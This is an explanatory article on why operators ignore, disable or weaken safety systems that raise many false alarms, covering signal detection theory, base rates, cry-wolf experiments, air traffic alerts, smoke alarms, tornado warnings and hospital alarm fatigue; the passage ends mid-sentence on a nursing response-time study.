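# Why operators bypass safety systems that raise too many false alarms

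## What is an over-cautious safety system, and why are most of its alarms false?

On 29 October 2024, as the Ilford Recorder reported that day, London's fire service stopped sending crews to automatic fire alarms in most offices, industrial estates and other non-residential buildings between 7am and 8.30pm, unless a person calls to confirm a fire. The reason, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*, is that less than 1% of automatic calls from non-residential buildings turn out to be fires.

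A safety system is over-cautious when it responds to such slight signs of danger that most of its alarms or interventions occur when there is no danger. Smoke detectors, hospital monitors, plant shutdown systems, collision warnings in cars and some cockpit alerts often fit this description. Their designers usually accept the false alarms because a missed danger can kill. People who live or work with the system may then stop responding to it, disable it or have it weakened, so it can fail to protect them even if it detects almost every hazard.

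### The terms

A *false alarm* is an alarm or automatic intervention that occurs when the hazard it signals is absent. A *nuisance alarm* is correct by the system's own rule but calls for no action, as when smoke from burnt toast sets off a kitchen smoke alarm. The two categories overlap. The toast alarm is also a false alarm if the hazard it signals is a house fire. An alarm for a low oxygen level that a nurse is already treating is only a nuisance alarm, because the hazard is real.

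Industries define false alarms differently. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) advice to aircraft makers on cockpit alerts, uses "false alert" only for an alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. If the system works as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, it is a "nuisance alert". A healthy sensor that reacts to a harmless situation therefore produces a nuisance alert in the FAA's vocabulary and a false alarm in the wider sense above. According to *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, a guide from the consultancy E2G, the process industries' standard on alarm management, ANSI/ISA 18.2, counts an alarm as a nuisance if it sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or if it does not clear after the operator has dealt with the cause. False alarm rates from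 a cockpit and a refinery may therefore count different things.

A *spurious trip* is an automatic shutdown of a plant or machine when nothing dangerous has happened.

An *inhibit* is a built-in rule that stops a system from alerting in given conditions, often to avoid nuisance alarms. The FAA recommends inhibits where an alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew, where the crew doesn't need the information, and where one higher-level alert can replace several that follow from it. A crew may also set an inhibit by hand. For example, pilots who plan to land with an unusual flap setting can silence the expected configuration alert in advance, as long as the cockpit clearly shows that they have done so. A *bypass* is any act that takes a safety system out of use, temporarily or permanently, by switching it off, overriding it or suppressing its output. A manual inhibit has features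 of both, because the crew suppresses an alert but does so through a control that the designers provided and made visible.

### Systems that warn and systems that act

Some safety systems, such as smoke alarms and forward collision warnings in cars, tell a person about a hazard and leave the response to that person. Others respond by themselves, for example by shutting down a reactor, braking a train or closing a valve. An example from robotics and machine learning is the *safety filter*, which checks each action that a controller proposes and blocks or replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. A *resolution advisory* falls between the two kinds. It is an instruction from an aircraft's collision avoidance system to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, which the pilots normally carry out themselves.

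A false warning takes up attention and may prompt an unnecessary response, but the person can decline to respond. A false automatic intervention has already happened by the time anyone can judge it. In their 2008 paper *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand list the consequences as lost production, stress on the affected components, and new hazards while the operators restore the system. Operators who are tired of false warnings can ignore them, but to stop false shutdowns they have to tamper with the mechanism or persuade someone to change it.

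Operators show *compliance* when they act on an alarm, and *reliance* when they trust that all is well because no alarm is sounding. An over-cautious system mostly puts compliance at risk, because its silence remains highly informative even when its alarms have become nearly uninformative.

### How a safety system loses its effect

People ignore it, people switch it off, or its owner weakens it.

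An operator who ignores an alarm leaves the device intact. The *cry-wolf effect* is a slower or less frequent response to alarms, caused by earlier false ones. Hospital staff and researchers use the term *alarm fatigue* when staff become less responsive because there are so many alarms. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety network, first attributes the problem to the number of alerts, then adds that most of them are clinically inconsequential. The suspected cause of the cry-wolf effect is therefore the share of alarms that are false, while that of alarm fatigue is the number of alarms of any kind, though a busy ward usually has many alarms and a high share of false ones.

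Disabled alarms are easiest to count in homes. In 2015, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US standards body, reported that 46% of smoke alarms that were present but did not operate in fires had missing or disconnected batteries, and that nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnecting them. For fires from 2012 to 2016, the share was 43%, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. In a 2010 poll described in NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, 73% of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year said cooking had set it off.

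These figures cover homes that burned, which are not typical. *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), funded by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, is a better guide to ordinary homes. Interviewers visited 1,060 households and tested the alarms in most of them. About 99% of households had a smoke alarm, up from 88% in the commission's 1994 report, yet an estimated 16% had no working alarm of either type. Nearly all of that 16% owned alarms that did not work. Some of those alarms must have failed because of age or flat batteries, so the share of homes that have silenced every alarm out of annoyance is probably lower than 16%.

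The owner who weakens a system may be a manufacturer, a hospital, a plant manager or a public authority. Owners raise the threshold, add inhibits, lengthen the delay before the alarm, or require a second sign of danger before anyone responds. London's fire brigade did the last of these, as almost every other UK fire service already had, according to the BBC's *London firefighters to halt automatic alarm callouts*. Weakening differs from the other two because somebody decides on it, usually with figures available, and it can leave people safer if the alarms it removes carried no useful information. PSNet's advice to hospitals includes removing inconsequential alerts and letting only severe ones interrupt the clinician.

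### Where the threshold sits

The standard account of alarms comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to describe any device or person that must tell a signal from background noise. The theory can be drawn as two bell-shaped curves above a horizontal axis that gives the strength of a detector's reading, such as the density of particles in the air. The left curve shows how often each reading occurs when all is safe, and the right curve shows how often each occurs when the hazard is present. The curves overlap because steam from a shower, for example, can give a stronger reading than a smouldering cable.

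A vertical line through the picture marks the threshold, and the detector sounds for every reading to the right of it. The hazard curve shows *hits* to the right of the line and *misses* to the left. The safe curve shows false alarms to the right and correct silence to the left. The *hit rate* is the share of hazards that set off the alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe checks that set it off, not the share of alarms that are false.

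Moving the line to the left turns misses into hits, but it also turns correct silences into false alarms. Moving it to the right does the reverse. No position of the line removes both errors as long as the curves overlap. An engineer can reduce both only by moving the curves further apart, with a better sensor or by combining several measurements. In the theory, *sensitivity* is the distance between the curves, and the *criterion* is the position of the line. In everyday speech, a "more sensitive" alarm is usually one with a lower threshold, but lowering the threshold does not change sensitivity in the theory's sense.

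### Why engineers set the threshold low

Most alarms are false mainly because missing a hazard does far more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose a miss does 100,000 times as much harm. Sounding the alarm then does less expected harm than staying silent whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 1 in 100,000. An alarm near that limit is almost certain to be false but still worth sounding. By this reasoning, a well-set system should produce many false alarms.

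Warning earlier also leads to more false alarms. Jones describes the trade-off in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings: an earlier warning gives the driver more time and distance to avoid a crash, but the danger would more often have passed without it.

Plant designers also generally build automatic shutdown systems to stop the process if a component of the system fails or the power goes out. This prevents a broken protection system from leaving the plant running unprotected, but according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, it may make the system prone to stopping the plant unnecessarily. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industry, therefore requires designers to specify the highest rate of these spurious trips that they will allow for each safety function.

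Developers of hospital software have also been reluctant to remove alerts, according to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, because they fear that a court would hold them liable if a patient came to harm without a warning. An alert that clinicians repeatedly dismiss exposes the developer to much less legal risk. Each alert may also be defensible when its developer considers it alone, but clinicians get the alerts from every device on the ward.

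All of these arguments assume that a false alarm does little harm, and the cost calculation also assumes that the thousandth does no more harm than the first. Aviation regulators disagree. FAA (2022) requires that cockpit alerts "minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts", and the FAA's earlier guidance explains that frequent false alerts add to the crew's workload, lower their confidence in the system and affect how they react to a real alert.

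### Why so few of the alarms are true

How much an alarm should worry an operator depends on the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can learn this share from experience but cannot directly observe the hit rate and false alarm rate in the specification. The share depends on both the detector and the *base rate*, which is how often the hazard is present in the situations the system checks.

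Bayes' rule connects them. The probability of a hazard given an alarm equals the probability of an alarm given a hazard, times the probability of a hazard, divided by the probability of an alarm from any cause. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. A true alarm occurs in h × b of all checks, and a false alarm in f × (1 − b) of them. Therefore:

Positive predictive value = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

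A detector that catches 99% of hazards and alarms falsely in only 1% of safe checks will still raise mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. If a hazard is present in 1 check in 10,000, a million checks will include 100 hazards, and the detector will catch 99 of them. It will also raise false alarms in 1% of the 999,900 safe checks, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, would be true, because safe checks far outnumber hazardous ones.

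If the engineers cut false alarms from 1% of safe checks to 0.01%, the million checks produce about 100 false alarms and 99 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 2 is true. If they instead caught all 100 hazards but left the false alarm rate at 1%, only about 1 alarm in 100 would still be true.

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold while still catching 99% of hazards takes a better detector. If the engineers only raise the threshold on the old one, it will catch only about 82% of them, assuming the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide.

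| Per million checks, 100 of them with a hazard | Original detector | Better detector | Original detector, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 99 | 99 | 82 |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 1% | about 50% | about 45% |

A larger share of the original detector's alarms would be true in a place where the hazard is more common. If the hazard were present in 1 check in 100, exactly half of the alarms would be true, with no change to the device. A manufacturer who tests the detector on a bench, where half of the trials may include the hazard, will see hardly any false alarms and can honestly report that the product is excellent. In a 1997 paper on why people use or neglect automation, Parasuraman and Riley traced much of the neglect to false alarms, which they said often occur because no one considered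 the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

A detector's silence, by contrast, is more trustworthy when the hazard is rare. In the first version of the example, the detector stays quiet in 989,902 checks and is wrong in one of them. Manzey and colleagues call the share of silences that are correct the *negative predictive value*, and note that it tends to rise as the base rate falls. Someone who works with a detector for a rare hazard therefore has excellent reason to trust its silence (reliance) but little reason to act on its alarms (compliance).

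A second source of evidence can make an alarm more reliable without any change to the detector. If an alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, confirmation by an independent and equally accurate check raises that chance to about 1 in 2. London's rule works this way, with a human caller as the second check. Independence is hard to achieve, since steam that sets off one smoke detector will probably set off the one beside it, and the human check needs somebody in the building who is awake and able to look. The brigade still answers every automatic alarm at night, and by day it goes without confirmation to hospitals, care homes, hotels and prisons.

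## Do people stop responding when most alarms are false?

In laboratory studies, people usually stop responding when most alarms are false, if they cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Results vary more in studies of air traffic controllers, householders and people who live with tornado warnings, and the differences help show what the effect depends on.

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described an early series of experiments with volunteers who expected an electric shock. Three successive warnings came before it, lasting three minutes in total, and the volunteers could protect themselves at any point during that time. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied fear as well as protective behaviour, because someone can become calmer about a threat and still take the precaution. In one experiment he put volunteers under time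 pressure to try to separate the two. In another he explained why earlier alarms had been false, to see whether this would restore belief in the warnings. He concluded that a few false alarms are enough to weaken people's defences against a later danger, whether or not the alarms were deliberate.

Most operators hear alarms while doing other work, unlike a volunteer who has little to think about except a coming shock. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) came closer to operators' conditions by interrupting 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all or none.

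Probability matching is a poor strategy if the operator can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and an operator answers 25 of the 100 at random. On average, about 6 of those 25 will be true, so the operator will miss about 19 real hazards. The operator will also correctly ignore about 56 false alarms, making about 62 correct decisions in all. Ignoring every alarm would give 75 correct decisions, and answering every alarm would catch all 25 hazards.

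Which of those two is better depends on the loss from each kind of error, just as the engineer's choice of threshold does. If F is the loss from responding to a false alarm and M the loss from ignoring a true one, responding gives the smaller average loss whenever the share of true alarms is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If the two losses are equal, an operator should answer every alarm when more than half are true and none when fewer than half are. If the loss from a miss is nine times as large, the dividing line falls to 10%. Answering a quarter of the alarms never gives a smaller average loss than the better of answering all or none.

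People also respond more slowly as fewer warnings are true. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but clearly shifted to slow responses at 25%.

An alarm's perceived urgency somewhat changes how people respond when many alarms are false. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, which appears to cover the same experiment with 138 students, reported that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task both had modest effects on how often people responded. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms they perceived as urgent, which reduced the harm done by earlier false alarms.

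### Why false alarms and misses damage trust differently

These experiments mostly concern compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished it from reliance on the alarm's silence. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. Students whose indicator gave no valid information partly adjusted to this, but were still responding to its warnings at the end of the experiment. They found the useless warning hardest to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging.

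Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, then analysed how a rational person would respond. Compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. For example, a cockpit light may warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. If the light has come on many times without ice, the pilot has a reason to doubt it the next time, but not to watch the temperature gauge while it is off. Finding ice while the light was off would be a reason to watch the gauge, but not to doubt the light when it comes on.

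A false alarm also interrupts people, and they usually discover that nothing is wrong. When the system misses a real problem, no alarm sounds, so they may find out only from the damage, if at all.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared the effects of false alerts and misses. Four groups flew a simulated drone. One had no automatic monitor for the drone's systems, and one had a perfect monitor. The other two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and one with a high threshold that produced misses. The study tracked where participants looked, and the results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

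Other experiments suggest that false alarms damage both kinds of trust. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that an aid prone to false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while an aid prone to misses lowered only reliance. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did. One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, list how obvious an automatic system's errors are among the things that can change how much people depend on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, tested the independence of the two responses again, and Manzey and colleagues count its result as further evidence that false alarms affect both. If that is right, an over-cautious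 system can make people trust it less even when it is correctly silent.

### What happens when people can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people, most or all of them students, who operated a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product passed each minute, and a light showed green for a good container and red for a faulty one. The participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Between decisions they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for passing a faulty container or reworking a good one.

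The detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers between groups, from 5% to 81%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Each participant practised on 100 containers, hearing a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the detector's real results, so they knew how far they could trust it.

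| Version | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Other work | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 56 | No | Arithmetic | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second round |
| Quick check | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Arithmetic | Checked almost all alarms |
| Slow check | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Arithmetic | Still checked most alarms |
| Extra work | 60 | Yes | Arithmetic and operating coolant valves | Ignored most alarms |

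Thirty-five participants had alarms that were true half of the time or less and no way to check them. By the second round, 16 of them ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Of the 21 whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly every one. Those who ignored the less reliable alarms lost little. Ignoring a true alarm lost as many points as answering a false one, and the groups with less reliable alarms got more arithmetic done. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational in this situation, though not from the point of view of safety.

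The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when participants could open a menu to see the container's actual state. In the two groups whose alarms were least often true, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and only two people ignored more than half. These groups also made better decisions than the groups with more reliable alarms. Participants responded correctly to 98% of alarms when 10% were true, compared with 87% when 90% were true. Those with unreliable alarms checked nearly everything, while many with reliable ones trusted the alarm without checking and sent good containers for rework.

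Checking left less time for the arithmetic. In the three groups whose alarms were true half of the time or less, participants completed about 61 orders, roughly a fifth fewer than the 75 or so completed in the version without checks. They may have checked more than they needed to. Ignoring an alarm that was 10% likely to be true carried the same risk of a mistake as obeying one that was 90% likely to be true, and either mistake lost two points. But participants accepted that risk far more readily when the possible mistake was a needless rework than when it was a miss.

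Nearly doubling the time for a check made only a small difference, and just 3 of the 60 participants in that version ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task made a larger difference. With the extra task, participants ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. When 70% were true, most people obeyed the alarm without checking. Manzey and colleagues compared these versions across separate experiments without randomly assigning people to them, so the evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on the share of true alarms.

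Behavior during the silent periods supported Meyer's original distinction better than Dixon and colleagues' results did. In the version without checks, every participant whose green lights were at least 86% correct relied on them completely, even though between half and nine-tenths of the red lights in those groups were false. A few misses had a stronger effect when people could check. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, participants went from checking no green lights to checking about 40% of them. With the extra task, they checked only about 9%.

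Responding to an alarm in the experiments took a few mouse clicks. Stopping a pump or evacuating a building takes much more effort, which gives people more reason to ignore a doubtful alarm. But a miss in real life can do far more harm than losing two points, which gives them more reason to respond. The check in the experiments was also always right, and operators rarely have one that good.

### Air traffic controllers

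Air traffic controllers can usually check a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft may come too close together, because their radar screen shows both aircraft. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined whether controllers had stopped taking the alert seriously. That worry returned after the collision near Washington in January 2025. They analysed 495 alerts from US centres that control aircraft between airports, along with the aircraft's tracks and the controllers' actions. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

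Controllers left more alerts unanswered at the centres with more false ones. This may not be a cry-wolf effect, because the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often seen the conflict and told an aircraft to turn or change height before the alert came.

Both results can be true because ignoring a false alert is a correct decision. If controllers answered every true alert and ignored half of the false ones, a centre with 28 false alerts in every 100 would record 14 non-responses, and a centre with 58 would record 29. The second centre's controllers would appear twice as careless, though nobody at either centre had ignored a real conflict. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look separately at responses to true alerts, or at how long people take to respond.

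The study is a limited test of the effect. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true, a much higher share than many operators see, and the strongest effects in the laboratory appeared well below that level. The study was also observational, so controllers at busy and quiet centres may have differed in other ways.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a much poorer alert. Over 11 months in 2023, the system for an area of West African upper airspace produced 315 short-term conflict alerts, and three experienced reviewers judged 313 of them (99.4%) false. In 229 cases only one aircraft was present, but the system had drawn two tracks for it, one from radar and one from the aircraft's own position broadcasts, and warned of a collision between them. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

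Nineteen of 26 controllers said they usually examined a false alert before acknowledging it. The other seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen controllers reported more work, and ten reported poorer awareness of the traffic. No incident followed, and the researchers suggest that controllers relied on other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier. The survey data are self-reported, and with only two true alerts in 11 months, it would be nearly impossible to measure how well controllers respond to real ones. Still, about a quarter of this small group reported inhibiting the last automatic warning before a collision, even though they could check each alert on their screens.

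### Smoke alarms in homes

Smoke alarms allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give different alarms to similar households and check on them later. An ionisation alarm passes a small electric current through a chamber of air and sounds when smoke particles reduce the current. A photoelectric alarm shines a light inside a chamber and sounds when smoke scatters some of it onto a sensor. Ionisation alarms react more readily to the fine particles from frying and toasting, so they produce more nuisance alarms near a kitchen.

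Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, randomly assigned either an ionisation or a photoelectric alarm to 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. After 15 months, an ionisation alarm was 2.7 times as likely as a photoelectric one to have stopped working or been removed (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.1). The most common reason for both types was a missing or disconnected battery.

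An earlier comparison in Alaska found a similar difference. Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman (2000), in *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, put ionisation alarms in the homes of two villages and photoelectric alarms in those of two others. After six months, the rate of false alarms was more than eight times higher in the ionisation homes, and residents had disconnected 19% of the alarms there, compared with 4% in the photoelectric homes. Because each village received only one type, differences between the villages could explain some of the gap. The Washington trial largely avoids this problem because it assigned households at random.

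Random assignment shows that the type of alarm caused the difference in Washington, but nuisance alarms may not be the whole reason. The two types could drain batteries at different rates, and residents might take out a dead battery and forget to replace it. Still, annoyance is the most likely explanation, given the difference in false alarms in Alaska and people's known dislike of alarms set off by cooking.

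Removing a smoke alarm's battery is different from ignoring a red light in the laboratory, because a student who ignores one light can still respond to the next, while the resident has disabled the alarm for every later fire, including one at night when nobody is awake to smell smoke.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are often false because forecasters have to issue them before they can be sure whether a tornado will form or where it will go. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings for hazards with many false alarms gradually become less effective at prompting people to act. Research on tornadoes only partly supports this.

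Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used US records from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the false share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They also estimated that false alarms and the time between warning and tornado mattered about equally, so forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more often.

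Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with county records of false warnings. Neither the share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People who believed more warnings were false were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

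One study measured deaths, which are an objective outcome but show only indirectly how people responded. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may have more false warnings and also more deaths for other reasons, such as storms that form quickly or strike at night, and a statistical model may not fully adjust for these. The other study used a survey, which measures protective action more directly, but people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible. People who follow the weather closely may also notice more false warnings and be readier to take shelter, which would explain the surprising result.

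In a third study, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) also found that the real false alarm rate in a county did not predict what residents believed it was. Yet people in counties with higher real rates were less likely to have taken protective action. If that is right, false warnings can change behaviour even when people cannot say how many they have had. Differences between the counties that the studies did not measure could also explain the result.

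Experiments avoid that problem, but their participants face no real danger. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a cold night, some of them with advice from a decision aid. One version of the aid recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%). Another, with a lower threshold, recommended salting 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). Participants trusted the second aid less and were less likely to follow its advice. The researchers called the effect moderate, but the difference in reliability was small. The lower threshold added two correct recommendations and nine false ones.

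People can also tire of warnings that are not false in the usual sense. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises a thesis by Brenda Mackie on Australians in bushfire-prone areas. Warning fatigue made them pay less attention to warnings, but it was highest at the start of the fire season and fell as the season went on. The study linked this to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the coming season, which a count of false official warnings would miss.

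### Which conditions bring out the effect

Whether people can check an alarm quickly makes the clearest difference. Many students who could not check alarms ignored them, while nearly all of those who could check stopped ignoring them. The US controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and showed no cry-wolf effect. Checking takes time, though, and the effect returned when the students had more to do. Nurses can check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they often have several others to care for.

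The share of alarms that are true also matters, and it matters most when it is well below half. More than half of the US alerts were true, so we can infer little from the controllers' good record about how people respond to an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100. In West Africa, where the alert was wrong that often, at least one controller inhibited it despite having a way to check it.

People also need to notice that the alarms are false. The students received immediate feedback and saw the detector's exact record. A resident may get only a few tornado warnings a year and may never learn whether a tornado touched down a few miles away. This could be why the surveys found little connection between the real share of false warnings and what people believed, and why the effect of false alarms is harder to detect with tornado warnings than with a red light every few seconds.

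Smoke alarms are an exception to the rule about checking. Someone frying food knows at once that the house is not on fire, but still has to put up with the noise, and can stop it permanently by taking out the battery. Being able to check keeps people from ignoring true alarms by mistake, but the false ones are just as annoying. Where people can easily switch an alarm off, a high rate of nuisance alarms can therefore still leave them without protection.

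## What has alarm fatigue done in hospitals?

Nurses often take several minutes to answer a bedside alarm, and very few alarms need action. Investigators have blamed alarm fatigue for individual deaths, but nobody has reliably counted them. Several hospitals have cut their alarms by about half or more without recording a rise in emergencies, though it is unclear whether their patients fared better.

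### Why most monitor alarms need no action

A bedside monitor takes readings from electrodes on the patient's chest, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood and sometimes a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure. It raises three kinds of alarm. Parameter alarms go off when a reading stays outside its set limits for a few seconds. Arrhythmia alarms go off when the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and technical alarms go off when a sensor comes loose or the signal is too noisy to use.

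Hospital researchers call an alarm *actionable* if it is correct and the patient needs treatment or at least another clinician's opinion. Non-actionable alarms therefore include false alarms and nuisance alarms.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is a study of every alarm in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Seventeen of the patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest that month. There were about 22,000 audible alarms for each patient who had an arrest, although other events also warrant alarms.

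Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types by comparing the heart trace with other evidence. For example, an alarm was false if the monitor signaled that the heart had stopped while the blood pressure wave continued unchanged. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat. One patient produced 45% of all the alarms, so the overall figure may not describe a typical patient. Still, 87% of the alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm, were false, and those came from 183 patients.

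Even true alarms often needed no treatment. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and guidelines do not recommend drug treatment for shorter ones. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

Some of the false alarms came from the monitor's design. Brushing teeth can produce what looks like a deadly rhythm in six of the monitor's seven views of the heart, while the seventh looks normal. Drew and colleagues could check all seven, but the bedside screen displayed only two. Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted to the patient. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour during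 the patient's six-day stay. The nurse could have prevented many of them by raising the limit and silencing the alarm for the irregular heartbeat. The setting that helps the monitor recognise a pacemaker's beats was switched on for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Setting limits close to ordinary readings has a similar effect on oxygen alarms. *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023) reports that 41% of 1.12 million oxygen alarms at one hospital went off at a saturation of 88% or more, no more than two percentage points below the usual limit of 90%.

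Drew and colleagues studied one hospital, but others report similar proportions. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that under 1% to 26% of alarms were actionable in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and 1% on the one children's ward in the review. Definitions differed between the studies, which may explain some of the spread. According to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), children's wards average between 42 and 155 alarms a day for each monitored patient, and 9% to 25% of patients produce most of them.

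### Infusion pumps

Pumps that deliver drugs and fluids into a vein also sound alarms. *Over 65 million infusion pump alarms analyzed* (IVTeam, 2026) includes an abstract by Armistead and colleagues, who counted more than 65 million alarms during 62 million infusions at 107 US hospitals over 24 months, or slightly more than one per infusion. Cancer drugs often set off alarms for air in the tube, while drugs such as heparin, which prevents blood clots, more often set off alarms for a blockage between the pump and the patient.

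Alarms are much more frequent in some units than in others. Nyarko, Giuliano and Vital (2026), in *Intravenous smart pump alarms in everyday hospital use*, analysed two years of data containing about 5 million alarms. General children's units had 696 alarms for a blockage between the pump and the patient for every 100 infusions started.

Few of these alarms seem to matter clinically. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites an intensive care study in which pump alarms had a positive predictive value of 7.6%, compared with 36.2% for all medical devices. Karen Giuliano, a nursing professor who worked on both 2026 pump studies, says in AACN's *Journal Examines Safety Issues Around Use of IV Pumps* that most pump alarms are technical and that staff resolve them without changing the patient's treatment.

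But a blocked tube still needs attention, because the drug may not be reaching the patient. Many pump alarms are therefore correct and require a nurse to act, even though the patient is in no danger. Nurses can't ignore them as they might ignore a monitor alarm for a harmless extra heartbeat, so the main loss is time, during which they can't check other patients' monitors. The expert panel cites data in which nurses cleared about three-quarters of pump alarms within a minute but took more than four minutes to clear 8% of them.

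### Do nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms?

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is a video study of 40 patients and their 36 nurses at a Philadelphia children's hospital. The researchers filmed for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers who watched the recordings judged that 87.1% of the alarms about the patient's condition in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were not actionable.

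The researchers then selected alarms that might have been critical and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long it took the nurse to enter, or at least to look through the door or window, and counted how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. Their statistical model gave these response times:

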